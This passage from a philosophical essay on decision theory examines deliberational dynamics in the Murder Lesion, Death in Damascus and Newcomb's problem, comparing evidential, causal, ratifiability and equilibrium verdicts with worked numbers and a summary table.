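His proof that an equilibrium exists uses a fixed-point theorem, which requires her probabilities to change continuously. The proof would fail for a predictor who pays only people who end up less than certain of what they will do. Arntzenius replies that the laws of nature are plausibly continuous, and that no physical system obeying such laws could be that predictor.

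The requirement has a consequence that Arntzenius calls "odd, to say the least". He understands a mixed decision as a set of final probabilities for one's own acts, so his theory evaluates those probabilities and does not determine which acts are rational. This also allows him to keep the maxim. Mary will either shoot or refrain, and as soon as she knows which, she will rate the other option higher. She avoids foreseeable regret over her *decision* only because Arntzenius identifies the decision with her state of mind before she acts.

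Joyce agrees that Mary should judge her options from the equilibrium, but for a different reason. Her calculations keep producing free evidence until she gets there, and he thinks she shouldn't act on beliefs that leave it out. Once she is there, he evaluates her acts in the usual way, finds them equally good, and lets her pick. She need not match the odds of 0.321, and she may do something she knows she will regret, because her scores already take that regret into account, as Tereza's did in Damascus. The drawback is that his theory, like Arntzenius's, permits Mary's options without recommending any of them.

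Armendt drops the equilibrium requirement. On his view, the causal theory always ranks the options correctly by the agent's current beliefs, and if deliberation ends early, she should choose the option ranked highest at that point. Real deliberation takes time that she could spend on other things, so it can be rational to stop before equilibrium. He thinks Joyce would agree in cases where further thinking has drawbacks. For people who recognise an unstable problem, Armendt recommends simply picking an option, a shortcut that all three theories can accept.

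His view makes the advice depend on how fast a person's probability of acting changes as she deliberates. After one round at k = 10, shooting scores −0.46 and Mary should refrain. After one round at k = 50, her probability of shooting has risen only to 0.262, shooting still scores 1.4, and she should shoot. In both cases she had the same evidence and did the same amount of arithmetic. Armendt can answer that her beliefs when she stops are different in the two cases, and that a theory of choice has to work with the beliefs people have.

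Harper uses a game to illustrate a further worry, about where the loop begins. The first player can take a certain 0.6, or she can play L or R. If she plays L or R, a second player answers l or r without seeing which she played. L pays her 1 after l and nothing after r, while R pays her 0.8 after l and 0.2 after r. If she starts by thinking l and r equally likely, L and R both score 0.5, and she drifts towards the certain 0.6. Harper argues that she should do better. If she planned to play R, a clever opponent would answer r and leave her with 0.2, so R is not worth playing. An opponent who gets to move should therefore infer that she played L and give his best answer, l, which pays her 1. The deliberator in the model misses this argument because she starts from given probabilities and only adjusts them.

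Mary's starting figure of 0.24 is also questionable, because it is how often people in general shoot. If she knows that she follows the causal formula and that it now favours shooting, she has no reason to think she is only 24% likely to shoot.

### Conditioning once and conditioning repeatedly

Now suppose that Mary uses the regret decision criterion instead. She notices what she is inclined to do before she reflects, and assumes that this inclination tracks the lesion as closely as the act does. Then the figures for people who shoot apply to people inclined to shoot:

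| | P(lesion) | Value of shooting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined to shoot | 0.667 | −16.7 | Refrain |
| Inclined to refrain | 0.053 | 7.9 | Shoot |
| Updating until equilibrium, whatever the first inclination | 0.25 | 0 | Either |

Like the gamblers in the greedy casino, she should go against her inclination, whichever it is. She has no reason to reverse that decision, because a woman who felt like shooting still has a two-thirds chance of having the lesion after she decides to refrain.

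The difference lies in what the lesion's probability depends on. In Skyrms's loop, with the conditional probabilities held fixed, it is

P(lesion) = P(shoot) × 0.667 + P(refrain) × 0.053

where P(shoot) is how likely Mary *now* thinks she is to shoot. Nothing in this formula records what she felt like doing at first. Two women with opposite first inclinations both end up at 0.25, even if one was very probably ill and the other very probably healthy. The regret decision criterion fixes the probability at the value that the first inclination gave it, and ignores every later change of mind.

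Whether Mary should condition once or keep updating depends on how the lesion works. If it produces an early appetite for violence, her first inclination reveals it, and she should condition only once, because her second thoughts come from arithmetic that carriers and healthy people can do equally well. If the lesion instead supplies the nerve to pull a trigger, so that carriers follow through and others back out whatever their first inclination, her final choice reveals it, and she should keep updating.

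Choosing the wrong procedure can greatly lower the average payoff. Suppose there are 100 people and the lesion affects only the first inclination. If they all follow their inclinations, 24 shoot, 16 of them carriers, and the average payoff is −4. If everyone shoots, as the average-effect rule recommends, the average is 2. If everyone goes against their inclination, 76 shoot, only 4 of them carriers, and the average is 6. People who update until they are indifferent have discarded the useful evidence from their first inclination. Their average will be between 0 and 2 if they pick at random, and −4 if they break the tie by following their first inclination.

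In the opposite case, where only the final choice matters, a woman who is inclined to refrain but talks herself into shooting expects 7.9, while someone who knew how the lesion works would expect −16.7 for her.

Real cases may fall between these extremes, and then Mary should condition on both her inclination and her decision. Suppose she was inclined to shoot but has decided to refrain. Because the threshold is 0.25, her decision is stable if at least one in four of the people who made the same change have the lesion. Second thoughts could lower the probability that she has the lesion from 0.667 to 0.3, and refraining would still be best. If she was inclined to refrain but has decided to shoot, her decision is stable as long as no more than one in four of the people who made that change have the lesion. This second condition seems more doubtful, since people who overcome a reluctance to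 murder may often have the lesion.

Conditioning once also has a formal advantage. Arntzenius begins his paper with a principle of Bas van Fraassen's, *Belief Reflection*, according to which your probability for something should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have for it later. Before Mary notices her inclination, the average is

0.24 × 0.667 + 0.76 × 0.053 = 0.20

which is her present probability of having the lesion. But if she foresees that the loop will take her to 0.25 from wherever she starts, the principle requires her to be at 0.25 already. It's hard to see what would justify that figure. Of 100 people who deliberate in this way, 20 have the lesion, unless a taste for decision theory is itself a symptom, so on average they would all be too pessimistic.

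Arntzenius can accept the first half of this, since he holds that ideal agents start in equilibrium. Skyrms answers that the new information comes from computation, whereas ordinary conditioning was designed for observation. He compares it to what I. J. Good called "dynamic probability", which changes as a person thinks, without new information from outside. This may justify Mary in revising her probability, but it doesn't show that she should end at 0.25. That depends on whether 0.667 and 0.053 still apply to people who have repeatedly updated on their own leanings.

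### Can a deliberating agent predict her own choice?

The loop cannot start unless Mary has a probability for her own act, and some philosophers deny that she can have one while she is deciding. In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn argued that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the agent's own options. Isaac Levi defended a similar view for decades, usually under the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

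One of their arguments concerns the odds at which someone would bet on an event, a common measure of how likely she thinks it is. Suppose a diner thinks it 90% likely that she will order tea. Somebody offers her, for $60, a bet that pays $100 if she orders coffee. At her stated probability the bet is worth $10. But she can simply order coffee and make $40, so unless she cares a great deal about tea, she should accept. We therefore can't use her willingness to bet to measure how likely she thought coffee was, because it reflects what she would do for the money.

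Spohn and Levi also thought such probabilities would be useless, because a person chooses by comparing what her options would bring, and how likely she is to choose an option is no reason for or against it. Levi further argued that if Mary is certain she will choose rationally and knows which option is rational, she must regard the others as impossible. They are then no longer options for her, so she has nothing left to choose between.

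Wlodek Rabinowicz examined the arguments about betting and usefulness in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and concluded that, despite appearances, deliberation leaves room for self-prediction. Joyce, replying to Levi in the same year, objected that the betting argument relies on a poor account of how to measure belief. If offering a bet changes what someone will do, the bet measures her belief badly, but she may still have had a definite belief before the offer. Joyce agreed with Levi that beliefs about one's own acts do not help to justify a choice, but argued that they help to explain how a decision leads to action, because a person who decides to do something comes to believe that she will do it, and this belief tends to make itself true. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) rejects the main arguments for Levi's thesis.

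Joyce also pointed out that the causal formula doesn't require act probabilities. It uses P(K), and P(shoot) appears nowhere in it. In Murder Lesion, however, Mary's other beliefs determine one. If she gives the lesion a probability of 0.2 overall, 0.667 if she shoots and 0.053 if she refrains, then

0.2 = P(shoot) × 0.667 + (1 − P(shoot)) × 0.053

and the only solution is P(shoot) = 0.24. A follower of Levi would have to say that 0.667 and 0.053 are statistics about other people, which Mary may not apply to herself while she deliberates. Egan's objection then loses its force, because it depends on her expecting to miss if she shoots.

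The dispute does not affect the regret decision criterion. By the time Mary notices that she was about to shoot, that inclination is a fact about the past, and she can condition on it without predicting anything. Her second and third leanings are also past by the time she notices them, so she could condition on those too. But to do so she would need to know how common the lesion is among people who wavered as she did, and the story gives figures only for those who shot and those who refrained.

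## Can deliberation bring the evidential theory into line with the causal one?

Mary scored her options by the causal formula in every round. An evidential agent can deliberate in the same way using evidential values. Eells and Jeffrey both expected such an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because by the end of deliberation her act would no longer be evidence about the million. Huttegger finds them "somewhat cavalier" about how she reaches that point. Skyrms had worked through the steps in 1982 and found that she may never reach it.

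### How the evidential agent gets stuck

Let x be the probability a player gives to taking both boxes, M the proposition that the million is there, and d the gap between her two conditional probabilities:

d = P(M | one box) − P(M | both boxes)

As before, taking both boxes has the higher evidential value only when d is below 0.001, and d starts at 0.8 with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. If deliberation left d at 0.8, one-boxing would look better by 799,000 in every round, and the player would grow ever surer of taking one box. Mary's model did keep such conditional probabilities fixed. But this conflicts with the idea of a metatickle, since learning about her own beliefs and desires is supposed to make the player's act less informative about the prediction.

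Skyrms therefore let the gap shrink, and made two assumptions:

1. x rises when taking both boxes has the higher evidential value, and falls when taking one box does.
2. d depends continuously on x, and goes to zero as x approaches 0 or 1.

The first suits an agent who treats her present values as her best estimate of her final ones. The second formalizes what Eells and Jeffrey had said about an agent who is nearly certain what she will do.

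Suppose the player starts undecided. The gap is large, so one-boxing looks better and x falls. As x falls towards 0, the gap shrinks continuously towards 0, so it must equal 0.001 at some point p. There the two options score the same and x stops moving. This resting point is stable because x returns to p from either side. If x drops below p, the gap is smaller than 0.001, taking both boxes looks better, and x climbs back. If x is a little above p, it falls back.

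A second point q, close to 1, also makes the options equal, but it is unstable. Just below q the gap exceeds 0.001 and x falls to p. Just above q the gap is less than 0.001 and x rises to 1. Deliberation therefore has two stable end points, certainty of taking both boxes at x = 1 and lasting indecision close to one-boxing at x = p.

How close p and q are to 0 and 1 depends on the shape of the curve. If d = 3.2x(1 − x), which is 0.8 at x = ½ and 0 at both ends, then p is about 0.0003 and q about 0.9997. A player who begins less than 99.97% sure of taking both boxes ends up 99.97% sure of taking only one. Skyrms, quoted by Huttegger, describes her as almost sure of taking one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Since her options score equally at p, evidential decision theory arguably permits either, whereas the causal theory rules out one-boxing.

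The trap does not require huge stakes. Before Susan considers her urge, the lesion is 0.35 more probable given smoking than given abstaining. If she relied on deliberation alone, and this gap followed a curve of the same shape with its peak at 0.35, she would stall at about an 11% chance of smoking.

### Eells and the urgency to decide

Eells replied in 1984, keeping the second assumption and giving up the first. In his model an agent also has an attitude to how soon she must act, and in the later stages of deliberation a pressing need to decide makes her avoid indecision. He thought x would naturally be very close to 1 or 0 at the moment of choice, and he argued that the evidential agent would then take both boxes.

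The idea that deliberation can bring the two theories into line has some merit. A player who is certain of her choice has no gap left, so she scores two-boxing 1,000 higher, whichever choice it is. She therefore ought to reconsider if she is certain of taking one box, but has no reason to if she is certain of taking both.

Reaching two-boxing is harder. A player stuck at p is almost certain that she will one-box, and if she moves gradually towards two-boxing, she must cross a region where one-boxing looks better by hundreds of thousands. Khan notes that Eells, unlike Skyrms, worked with a discontinuous process, and a player who can jump might get past this region. But impatience gives her a reason only to leave p, and Huttegger doubts that it would be enough by itself to lead her to two-box rather than one-box.

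His main complaint is that Eells has replaced evidential decision theory, when the metatickle defence was meant to reach the causal verdict while changing that theory as little as possible. An agent's preferences between outcomes do not reflect whether she rushes or procrastinates, so a theory in which this affects her choice is a new, deliberative decision theory that includes parts of the old one. A defender could answer that a dislike of delay is also a preference and belongs in the utilities. That seems right, but delay is equally unwelcome whichever option she takes, so the dislike would explain why she stops deliberating but would not change how she ranks the boxes.

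### Letting the gap close by itself

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's first assumption but replaces the second, that finishing deliberation means being certain what one will do. He thinks this is too narrow, because an agent might finish thinking and still be undecided, with her options no longer evidence about anything. In Skyrms's model, the stuck player has stopped thinking while her options are still evidence about the million. Huttegger doubts that this matches what Eells had in mind.

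So he lets the two conditional probabilities change regardless of how x changes. The lower one rises and the higher one falls, and once they are equal they stay equal. He calls this the *independence dynamics*.

A simple version can be drawn in a square. Suppose the predictor is equally reliable about both kinds of player, so that P(M | one box) is always 1 − P(M | both boxes). Each point's distance from the left edge is x, and its height is P(M | both boxes). An undecided player facing the 90% predictor starts halfway across and a tenth of the way up.

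The two conditional probabilities are equal along a horizontal line across the middle of the square, at height 0.5. Huttegger calls this line the *Eells-Jeffrey manifold*. Points above and below the line drift towards it. Sideways movement depends on which option scores higher. With Newcomb's payoffs, the scores are equal at height 0.4995, just under the middle line. Points below that height drift left, towards taking one box, and points above it drift right, towards taking both.

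The undecided player therefore moves up and to the left at first. Once she passes height 0.4995, she moves right until she reaches the midpoint of the right-hand edge, where she is certain to take both boxes. Every path that starts inside the square ends there. In Skyrms's model she would have stopped at the turning point, because the options score equally there. Here the gap keeps shrinking, so she continues past that point.

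A numerical example shows how lopsided deliberation can be. Suppose each round halves the gap, and the player adjusts x by the rule Skyrms borrowed from biology, which multiplies her odds of taking both boxes by V(both boxes)/V(one box).

| Rounds completed | Gap d | Probability of taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.14 |
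| 2,000 | almost 0 | 0.54 |
| 4,000 | almost 0 | 0.98 |

Her probabilities reverse direction after ten rounds but take nearly two thousand to return to their starting values, because one-boxing led by up to 799,000 before the reversal and two-boxing never leads by more than 1,000 after it. This slow return need not change her choice. If she had to choose after fifty rounds and took the option with the higher current score, she would take both boxes, although she had thought this only about 2% likely. An agent who knows that she follows her scores could also have revised her forecast much faster.

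In the square, the player ends up sure that she will take both boxes but thinks the million is as likely to be there as not, which is odd if the predictor is any good. Huttegger traces this to the assumption that the two conditional probabilities always add up to 1. When they vary separately, the diagram becomes a cube, and the player can end with any probability for the million, as long as it is the same for both choices. He adds the stipulation that a player who is certain she will take both boxes becomes certain that the opaque box is empty. All paths then lead to that state. Other stipulations would change her final opinion about the million but not her choice.

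### Does the model show that the gap closes?

Huttegger closes the gap by assuming that his player *expects* the two conditional probabilities to be equal when she finishes deliberating. He supports this assumption by asking why a sophisticated deliberator would stop merely because her options score the same. As long as her act is still evidence about the million, more thought might uncover something relevant.

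That is a good reason for her to go on thinking, and it supports a tendency towards independence. As Huttegger says, to conclude that she reaches full independence, one must also assume that her probabilities and utilities will eventually capture everything her act could reveal. Eells made much the same claim in 1982. The model shows that Skyrms's trap is avoidable if the claim is true. It doesn't describe what the player learns in each round, or why learning it should bring the two figures closer.

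Huttegger also argues that the trap is fragile. If the gap stops closing as soon as the options score equally, a slight disturbance towards independence would tip the scores in favour of taking both boxes, and deliberation would start again. This is true if the gap is free to stay at its new, smaller size. For Skyrms, the size of the gap depends on x alone, so the disturbance would not last and x would return to p.

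Skyrms's second assumption is no better supported, however. It implies that a player can learn about her own motives only by becoming surer of what she will do. But she might fully understand why each option tempts her and still be torn between them, a possibility that Huttegger's model allows.

### Agents who expect not to be fully effective

Huttegger does not think deliberation always leads to independence. It can go in circles and yield no information, or the player may believe that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she does. In the square, suppose that reflection can reduce the gap from 0.8 only to 0.01, because the predictor also relies on something she can't detect. Her path levels off at height 0.495, just below the height at which the scores are equal. One-boxing stays ahead by 9,000, so she keeps moving left, towards one-boxing. If the gap had shrunk to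 0.0005, she would have taken both boxes without reaching full independence.

Huttegger describes a player with a large remaining gap as lacking *integrity*. An agent acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her probabilities, her utilities and a decision rule that she accepts as correct. A player who lacks it thinks that something else influences her choices and that an outsider can exploit this influence, and she expects not to be fully effective as an agent. Huttegger holds that the theories still conflict in Newcomb's problem only for such players, and that agents with integrity are the most natural subject for decision theory.

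Huttegger answers Lewis's objection about people without full self-knowledge by arguing that every decision theory is demanding to use. The causal theory, for instance, requires probabilities for all the relevant causal hypotheses. He thinks that when we compare two theories as guides, we should compare their best versions. He also borrows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's remark about games that if people can have unconscious beliefs, they can have unconscious beliefs about their beliefs. Deliberation may then use self-knowledge that the agent could not put into words.

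Huttegger's position is weaker than one that goes back to Frank Ramsey, who wrote that a person's present choice is, for that person, irrelevant to any past event. If Ramsey was right, taking one box never gives the player evidence about what the predictor did, and no deliberation is needed to bring the two theories into line. Huttegger limits the claim to agents with integrity who have finished deliberating.

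A committed one-boxer can accept all of this and still insist that the predictor knows more than the player does. The usual story leaves open whether the predictor has read only the player's beliefs and desires or has found something in her brain that she will never notice. What evidential decision theory recommends depends on which of these the player believes.

Huttegger adds that a causal agent who lacks integrity is in an equally uncomfortable position. She takes both boxes, but she too believes that something besides her reasons is moving her, so she may "choose correctly for the wrong reasons". Her problem seems milder than the evidential agent's because, although hidden influences may make her wrong about why she acts, they don't change how she ranks the options in Newcomb's problem.

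### The plane of indifference

Khan applied Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus. Write s for the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that Tereza stays in Damascus, and f for the probability that he is in Aleppo given that she flees there. With the payoffs used before, her evidential values are

V(stay) = 10s

V(flee) = 9(1 − f) − f = 9 − 10f

and they are equal when

s + f = 0.9

The points that satisfy this equation form a plane in the cube whose dimensions are s, f and Tereza's probability of fleeing. Khan calls it the *plane of indifference*. Tereza drifts towards staying if s + f is above 0.9 and towards fleeing if it is below. More generally, if survival is worth a, death is worth b and the journey costs c, the critical sum is (a − b − c)/(a − b). If fleeing cost 4 instead of 1, the critical sum would be 0.6, and fewer starting points would lead her to flee.

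Newcomb's problem has a plane of indifference too, but there the equation involves a difference:

P(M | one box) − P(M | both boxes) = 0.001

This plane runs parallel to the surface on which the two probabilities are equal, and that whole surface lies on the two-boxing side. The player must therefore end up on that side, however the gap between the probabilities closes. In Damascus the plane cuts through the surface at right angles. Independence puts Tereza somewhere on the surface, but whether she then prefers to stay or to flee depends on her position on it.

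Under Huttegger's rules, s and f approach each other, but the rules don't determine where they meet. Suppose Death's book is right 99% of the time, so that s starts at 0.01 and f at 0.99.

| Where s and f meet | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | Tereza's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.9 | −0.9 | Stay |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Stay |
| 0.44 | 4.4 | 4.6 | Flee |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 8.9 | Flee |

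The specification of the tickle matters because two players with the same payoffs, the same opening beliefs and complete self-knowledge can reach opposite decisions if one of them revises s a little more than f.

Khan considers it unreasonable to revise only one of the two figures, since both reflect Death's reliability equally. She prefers a version she calls the *shortest-path independence dynamics*, in which they move towards each other at the same speed. Tereza's figures then meet at their average, 0.5, and she stays. But s rises exactly as fast as f falls, so their sum never changes and she can never cross the plane. Deliberation removes the correlation but leaves her preferring whichever option had the higher evidential value before she began.

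Sobel had drawn a similar lesson from the popcorn problem, where independence also fails to guarantee the causal answer. Khan's geometry gives a test for two options and two states. If the plane of indifference misses the surface of independence, any route to independence gives the causal answer. If it cuts the surface, one must also specify how the agent learns.

### What would count as agreement in Damascus?

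To decide whether the evidential agent has come into line, Khan compares her with a causal agent of Joyce's kind, who deliberates to an equilibrium. She puts this agent's probability of fleeing at 0.474, which does not fit her own payoffs. The two cities are equally good when Death is in Aleppo with probability 0.45, so if his book is right 99% of the time and Tereza flees with probability z,

0.99z + 0.01(1 − z) = 0.45

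z = 0.44 / 0.98 = 0.449

The slip does not damage Khan's argument, which needs only some definite number between 0 and 1. On the surface of independence, Tereza is in equilibrium when s and f both equal 0.45, whatever her probability of fleeing. To match the causal agent, she must reach that line with exactly the right probability of fleeing. This requires that s and f not take the shortest path (unless she was there from the start) and that the two processes run at just the right relative speeds. Khan concludes that such a reconciliation looks forced.

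The comparison is not entirely fair, because only the evidential agent has a tickle. Joyce's causal agent keeps the conditional probabilities at 0.01 and 0.99 throughout, while the evidential agent's converge. If the causal agent had the same self-knowledge, hers would converge too. If s and f approach 0.5 at the same rate, then once they are less than 0.1 apart, her probability that Death is in Aleppo cannot fall below 0.45, however sure she is of staying. Staying is then better by the causal formula too, so both agents stay.

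But this agreement has a strange result. Tereza is now certain that she will stay in Damascus, and she thinks it an even bet that Death is there, although his book is right about her 99% of the time. It is the same oddity as the two-boxer with even odds on the million. One can remove it by letting s and f, once they are equal, move together as Tereza's leaning changes. Their shared value would be an average of 0.99 and 0.01, weighted by how likely she currently thinks she is to flee and to stay:

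s = f = 0.99z + 0.01(1 − z)

Tereza's leaning is then evidence about Death, and her act adds no further evidence, which is close to what Jeffrey had in mind. Huttegger's conditions allow this, since they require only that equal probabilities remain equal. Fleeing scores higher when z is below 0.449, so z rises, and z falls when it is above that value. Tereza therefore settles at Joyce's equilibrium without needing lucky timing.

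The same weighting helps in the popcorn problem. The probability of popcorn is 0.96 if the man goes and 0.002 if he stays. The plain average of the two is 0.48. At that probability, going scores about −0.4 and staying about −1.0, so he goes, even though he was 95% sure the popcorn had sold out. If the average is weighted by his 5% chance of going, it falls to 0.05, and he stays.

With this specification the evidential agent agrees with the causal one in all three problems, but only because she now follows the causal procedure that Skyrms described. At every step she assigns each state a single probability, uses it to score both options, and revises it as her leaning changes, so the choice of weights already builds in the causal answer.

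Deliberation should remove only some correlations between acts and outcomes. A student deciding whether to study is more likely to pass if he studies, and introspection should not change that, because studying helps. Eells, as Sobel reports him, limited his claim to things that the agent believes its actions do not cause. Huttegger's rules can close the gap between one-boxing and two-boxing because the player already knows that her choice cannot put money in a box. An evidential agent who applied these rules would first have to separate causal correlations from the rest, and part of the appeal of Jeffrey's theory was that nobody had to do this. She could avoid it if knowing her own motives removed the correlation between one-boxing and the million but not the one between studying and passing. Eells's argument about beliefs and desires gives some reason to expect this, while the independence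 dynamics assumes it.

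## Which verdicts differ, case by case?

Different rules lead to different verdicts for Susan, Mary, Tereza and the gamblers, and a small change in the story sometimes changes the verdict under the same rule. The table gives the verdicts of six rules on seven cases. "Known" and "unknown" refer to whether the agent knows its inclination, and "reverse" means taking the option the agent was not inclined to take. The ratifiability column uses the causal version of the test, and the equilibrium column uses Skyrms's deliberation with causal utilities.

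| Case | Evidential, unknown | Evidential, known | Average-effect rule | Causal, known (regret criterion) | Ratifiable | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion, felt urge | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
| Smoking lesion, residual dependence | Abstain | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
| Greedy casino | Either | Reverse | Either | Reverse | Reverse | Reverse |
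| Murder Lesion | Refrain | Reverse | Shoot | Reverse | Neither | Either |
| Death in Damascus | Stay | Stay | Stay | Reverse | Neither | Either |
| Newcomb, predictor reads only the inclination | One box | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Newcomb, final choice carries further news | One box | One box | Both | Both | Both | Both |

### What the entries assume

The "unknown" column assumes that the agent considers itself typical of the population, so that its unexamined choices reflect its inclinations as other people's do. If the agent knows that it is choosing by calculation, several of these entries become doubtful.

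In the smoking case with a felt urge, the lesion influences smoking only through the urge, which Susan is certain she has. In the version with residual dependence, carriers who have the urge smoke more often than non-carriers who have it. The verdicts in the four causal columns are the same in both cases, because a cigarette adds 10 to Susan's score whether or not she has the lesion.

The casino row uses the original version, in which the two machines tie in both the customers' records and the inspectors' trial. In the "paradoxical switching" version, an evidential gambler who ignored his inclination would choose machine 1, while the average-effect rule would favour machine 2. The entries marked "reverse" would not change. The evidential "reverse" holds only if drink and lights do not influence who departs from an inclination. The entries for ratifiability and equilibrium hold only if the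 gambler remembers his first inclination and his decision reveals nothing further about drink or lights.

The Murder Lesion row combines two readings of the story. The entries where Mary knows her inclination assume that the lesion affects what she feels like doing before she deliberates, and that her deliberation gives no further evidence about the lesion. The ratifiability and equilibrium entries follow the philosophical literature, which applies the same figures to her decision or to her latest inclination. If the lesion caused only her initial appetite for violence, and Mary kept that in mind, both of those entries would become "reverse".

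Tereza's row assumes that Death's book matches her final choice 99% of the time. The average-effect rule also requires an overall probability that Death is in Aleppo. The entry assumes one half, so staying beats fleeing by 5 to 4. The rule would favour fleeing if that probability were below 0.45.

The "reverse" in Tereza's row is the shakiest entry in the table. Suppose she notices that she is inclined to stay, and let f be her probability of acting on that inclination. Death is then in Aleppo with probability

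0.01f + 0.99(1 − f)

and fleeing looks better only if this is below 0.45, which means that f must be above 0.551. (For someone inclined to flee, staying looks better if f is above 0.449.) But a person who knows that she follows the regret decision criterion does not expect to act on her inclination. If she expects to reverse it, f is low, and the calculation then favours going along with it after all. She can use the rule in Damascus only if she hasn't yet noticed that she uses it.

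### When the predictor reads only the inclination

In *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, a post on an internet forum, the predictor examines only the player's DNA and does not simulate her. The opaque box is empty if she has a "two-boxing gene" and holds the million otherwise.

Suppose similarly that a predictor reads the player's inclination and nothing else, and is right 90% of the time about players of either inclination. Write M for the presence of the million. For a player inclined to take one box,

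P(M | one box, inclined to one) = P(M | both boxes, inclined to one) = 0.9

because a late change of mind has no connection with anything the predictor saw. The evidential values are therefore the same as the causal ones: 900,000 for one box and 901,000 for both, or 100,000 and 101,000 for a player inclined to take both. Both theories recommend taking both boxes to both kinds of player. This is the tickle defence under the conditions that suit it best.

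If half of all players lean each way, a player who learns her own inclination changes her probability for the million from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1. Taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more whatever that probability is, so it is the only ratifiable option. In Skyrms's deliberation, her probability of taking both boxes rises in every round until she is certain she will do so.

The verdict is the same in the gene version if the gene influences the player only through an inclination she can recognise. If the gene also affects whether people follow their inclinations, her final choice is further evidence about her DNA, beyond what her inclination provides, and the case belongs in the last row of the table.

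### When the final choice carries further news

Let m₁ be the probability of the million given the player's inclination and one-boxing, and m₂ the probability given the same inclination and two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher evidential value when 1,000,000m₁ exceeds 1,000,000m₂ + 1,000, which gives the threshold met before:

m₁ − m₂ > 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

Only the gap between m₁ and m₂ matters, so a player who is nearly sure that the opaque box is empty faces the same threshold as one who is nearly sure that it is full. In Khan's general form, the threshold is c/(a − b), where the opaque box is worth a when full and b when empty, and the transparent box adds c.

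A gap of 0.001 is easy to produce. Suppose that the predictor nearly always works from the inclination, but that there is a chance r that it has foreseen the final choice instead, and that it is 90% accurate either way. Suppose too that the player's choice tells her nothing about which method it used. For a player inclined to take one box,

m₁ = 0.9

m₂ = 0.9(1 − r) + 0.1r = 0.9 − 0.8r

The gap is 0.8r whether the player is inclined to take one box or both, and it exceeds 0.001 once r exceeds 0.00125, or one chance in 800. When r is 0.01, a player inclined to take one box expects 900,000 from one box and 893,000 from both, so she takes one. A player inclined to take both expects 108,000 from one box and 101,000 from both, so evidential decision theory now advises her to go against her inclination.

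The same arithmetic applies if r measures the agent's own doubt instead of the predictor's habits. An evidential agent who is 99% sure that the predictor read only her inclination should still take one box. She should take both only if she is more than 99.875% sure, and it is hard to see how a player could learn enough about the predictor's methods to be that sure.

The causal verdicts don't change. Even if the predictor could have predicted either choice, the causal formula gives the million the same probability under both options, so taking both boxes wins by 1,000. Under Jeffrey's original, evidential test of ratifiability, however, the verdict depends on whether the predictor can foresee accidental slips between decision and act. If it can, a player who supposes she has decided to take both boxes may rate ending up with one box more highly, and two-boxing then fails the test.

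### Cultivating an inclination before the prediction

In every case so far, the predictor has already finished examining the player. If it hasn't, the player can still influence what it will find, so a causal theorist has a reason to care about her inclinations that doesn't depend on evidence.

Suppose the predictor reads only inclinations, and a player who leans towards both boxes could train herself beforehand to lean towards one. Training would make a favourable prediction more likely. If she then took both boxes, she would expect 901,000 instead of 101,000, so the training is worth up to 800,000 by the causal formula. The evidential formula gives the same value if she will know her inclination when she chooses. In that case, both theories recommend that she train herself to lean towards one box and then take both.

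Training can change the prediction only if it starts before the predictor takes its reading. Training that starts later has no value by the causal formula, and none by the evidential formula if she knows what her inclination was when the predictor read it. But an evidential agent who never found that out might still want to train, if people who had leaned towards one box all along were more likely to do so. She would then be training to get good news about an earlier state that she can no longer change, much as Susan would be if she gave up cigarettes. If the predictor reads DNA, even early training won't change the prediction, because practice can't remove the gene.

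A cultivated inclination is also useless if the predictor foresees the final choice and the player will abandon the inclination at the last moment. She then needs something that will still hold when she reaches the boxes. With a predictor who is 90% accurate about final choices, a causal agent who can bind herself to one-boxing beforehand expects 900,000, compared with 101,000 if she stays free to take both. She should pay up to 799,000 to bind herself, although once the prediction has been made, she would pay up to 1,000 to be released.

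An evidential agent in that position doesn't need to commit herself in advance, because she expects to take one box anyway. She does need to if she will see too much before choosing. MacDermott and colleagues work out such a case with two transparent boxes and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The predictor fills the second box if it expects the player to take only that box on seeing it full. Evidential and causal agents both take both boxes once they can see the money, and they expect about 11,000. If they committed in advance to leaving the thousand, they would expect about 990,000, so both would accept the commitment.

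Planning to take one box would not achieve the same result for a causal agent. When she reaches the boxes, the causal formula will favour taking both, so she will drop the plan. Everitt and colleagues call such planning time-inconsistent and trace it to an agent's mistaken forecast of its own later actions. A causal agent who forecasts correctly will rely on a binding device rather than a plan.

Some decision theorists would build the commitment into the theory. MacDermott and colleagues describe "updateless" versions of the causal and evidential theories, which select a decision rule without conditioning on what the agent has since observed. The rule can still take account of inclinations by specifying what to do for each one. In the casino, the best rule is still to reverse one's inclination. Against a predictor who reads only inclinations, the best rule is to take both boxes whatever one's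 inclination. The updateless causal agent takes one box only when the prediction depends on the rule itself.

Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue against the idea that a player could be predicted to one-box and then rationally take both boxes. They hold that a rational person's intentions are coherent over time, and compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball is hit. On their account, this coherence links the player's choice to the predictor's view of her through a common cause, and the standard argument for two-boxing is mistaken.

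They have a good point about intentions. Someone who knows that she will take both boxes can hardly intend to take one, so if the predictor reads intentions, she may be unable to form an intention to one-box and then drop it. Inclinations are less demanding, because a person can train a habit or a taste that she means to resist. Coherence explains why few players switch, but it doesn't show that a player who did switch would lose money, so it doesn't refute the causal argument. It gives more support to evidential one-boxing. If coherent people rarely depart from their inclinations, a departure could be quite informative about the person, and the gap in probability only has to exceed 0.001 to favour one-boxing.

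### Where the rules part company

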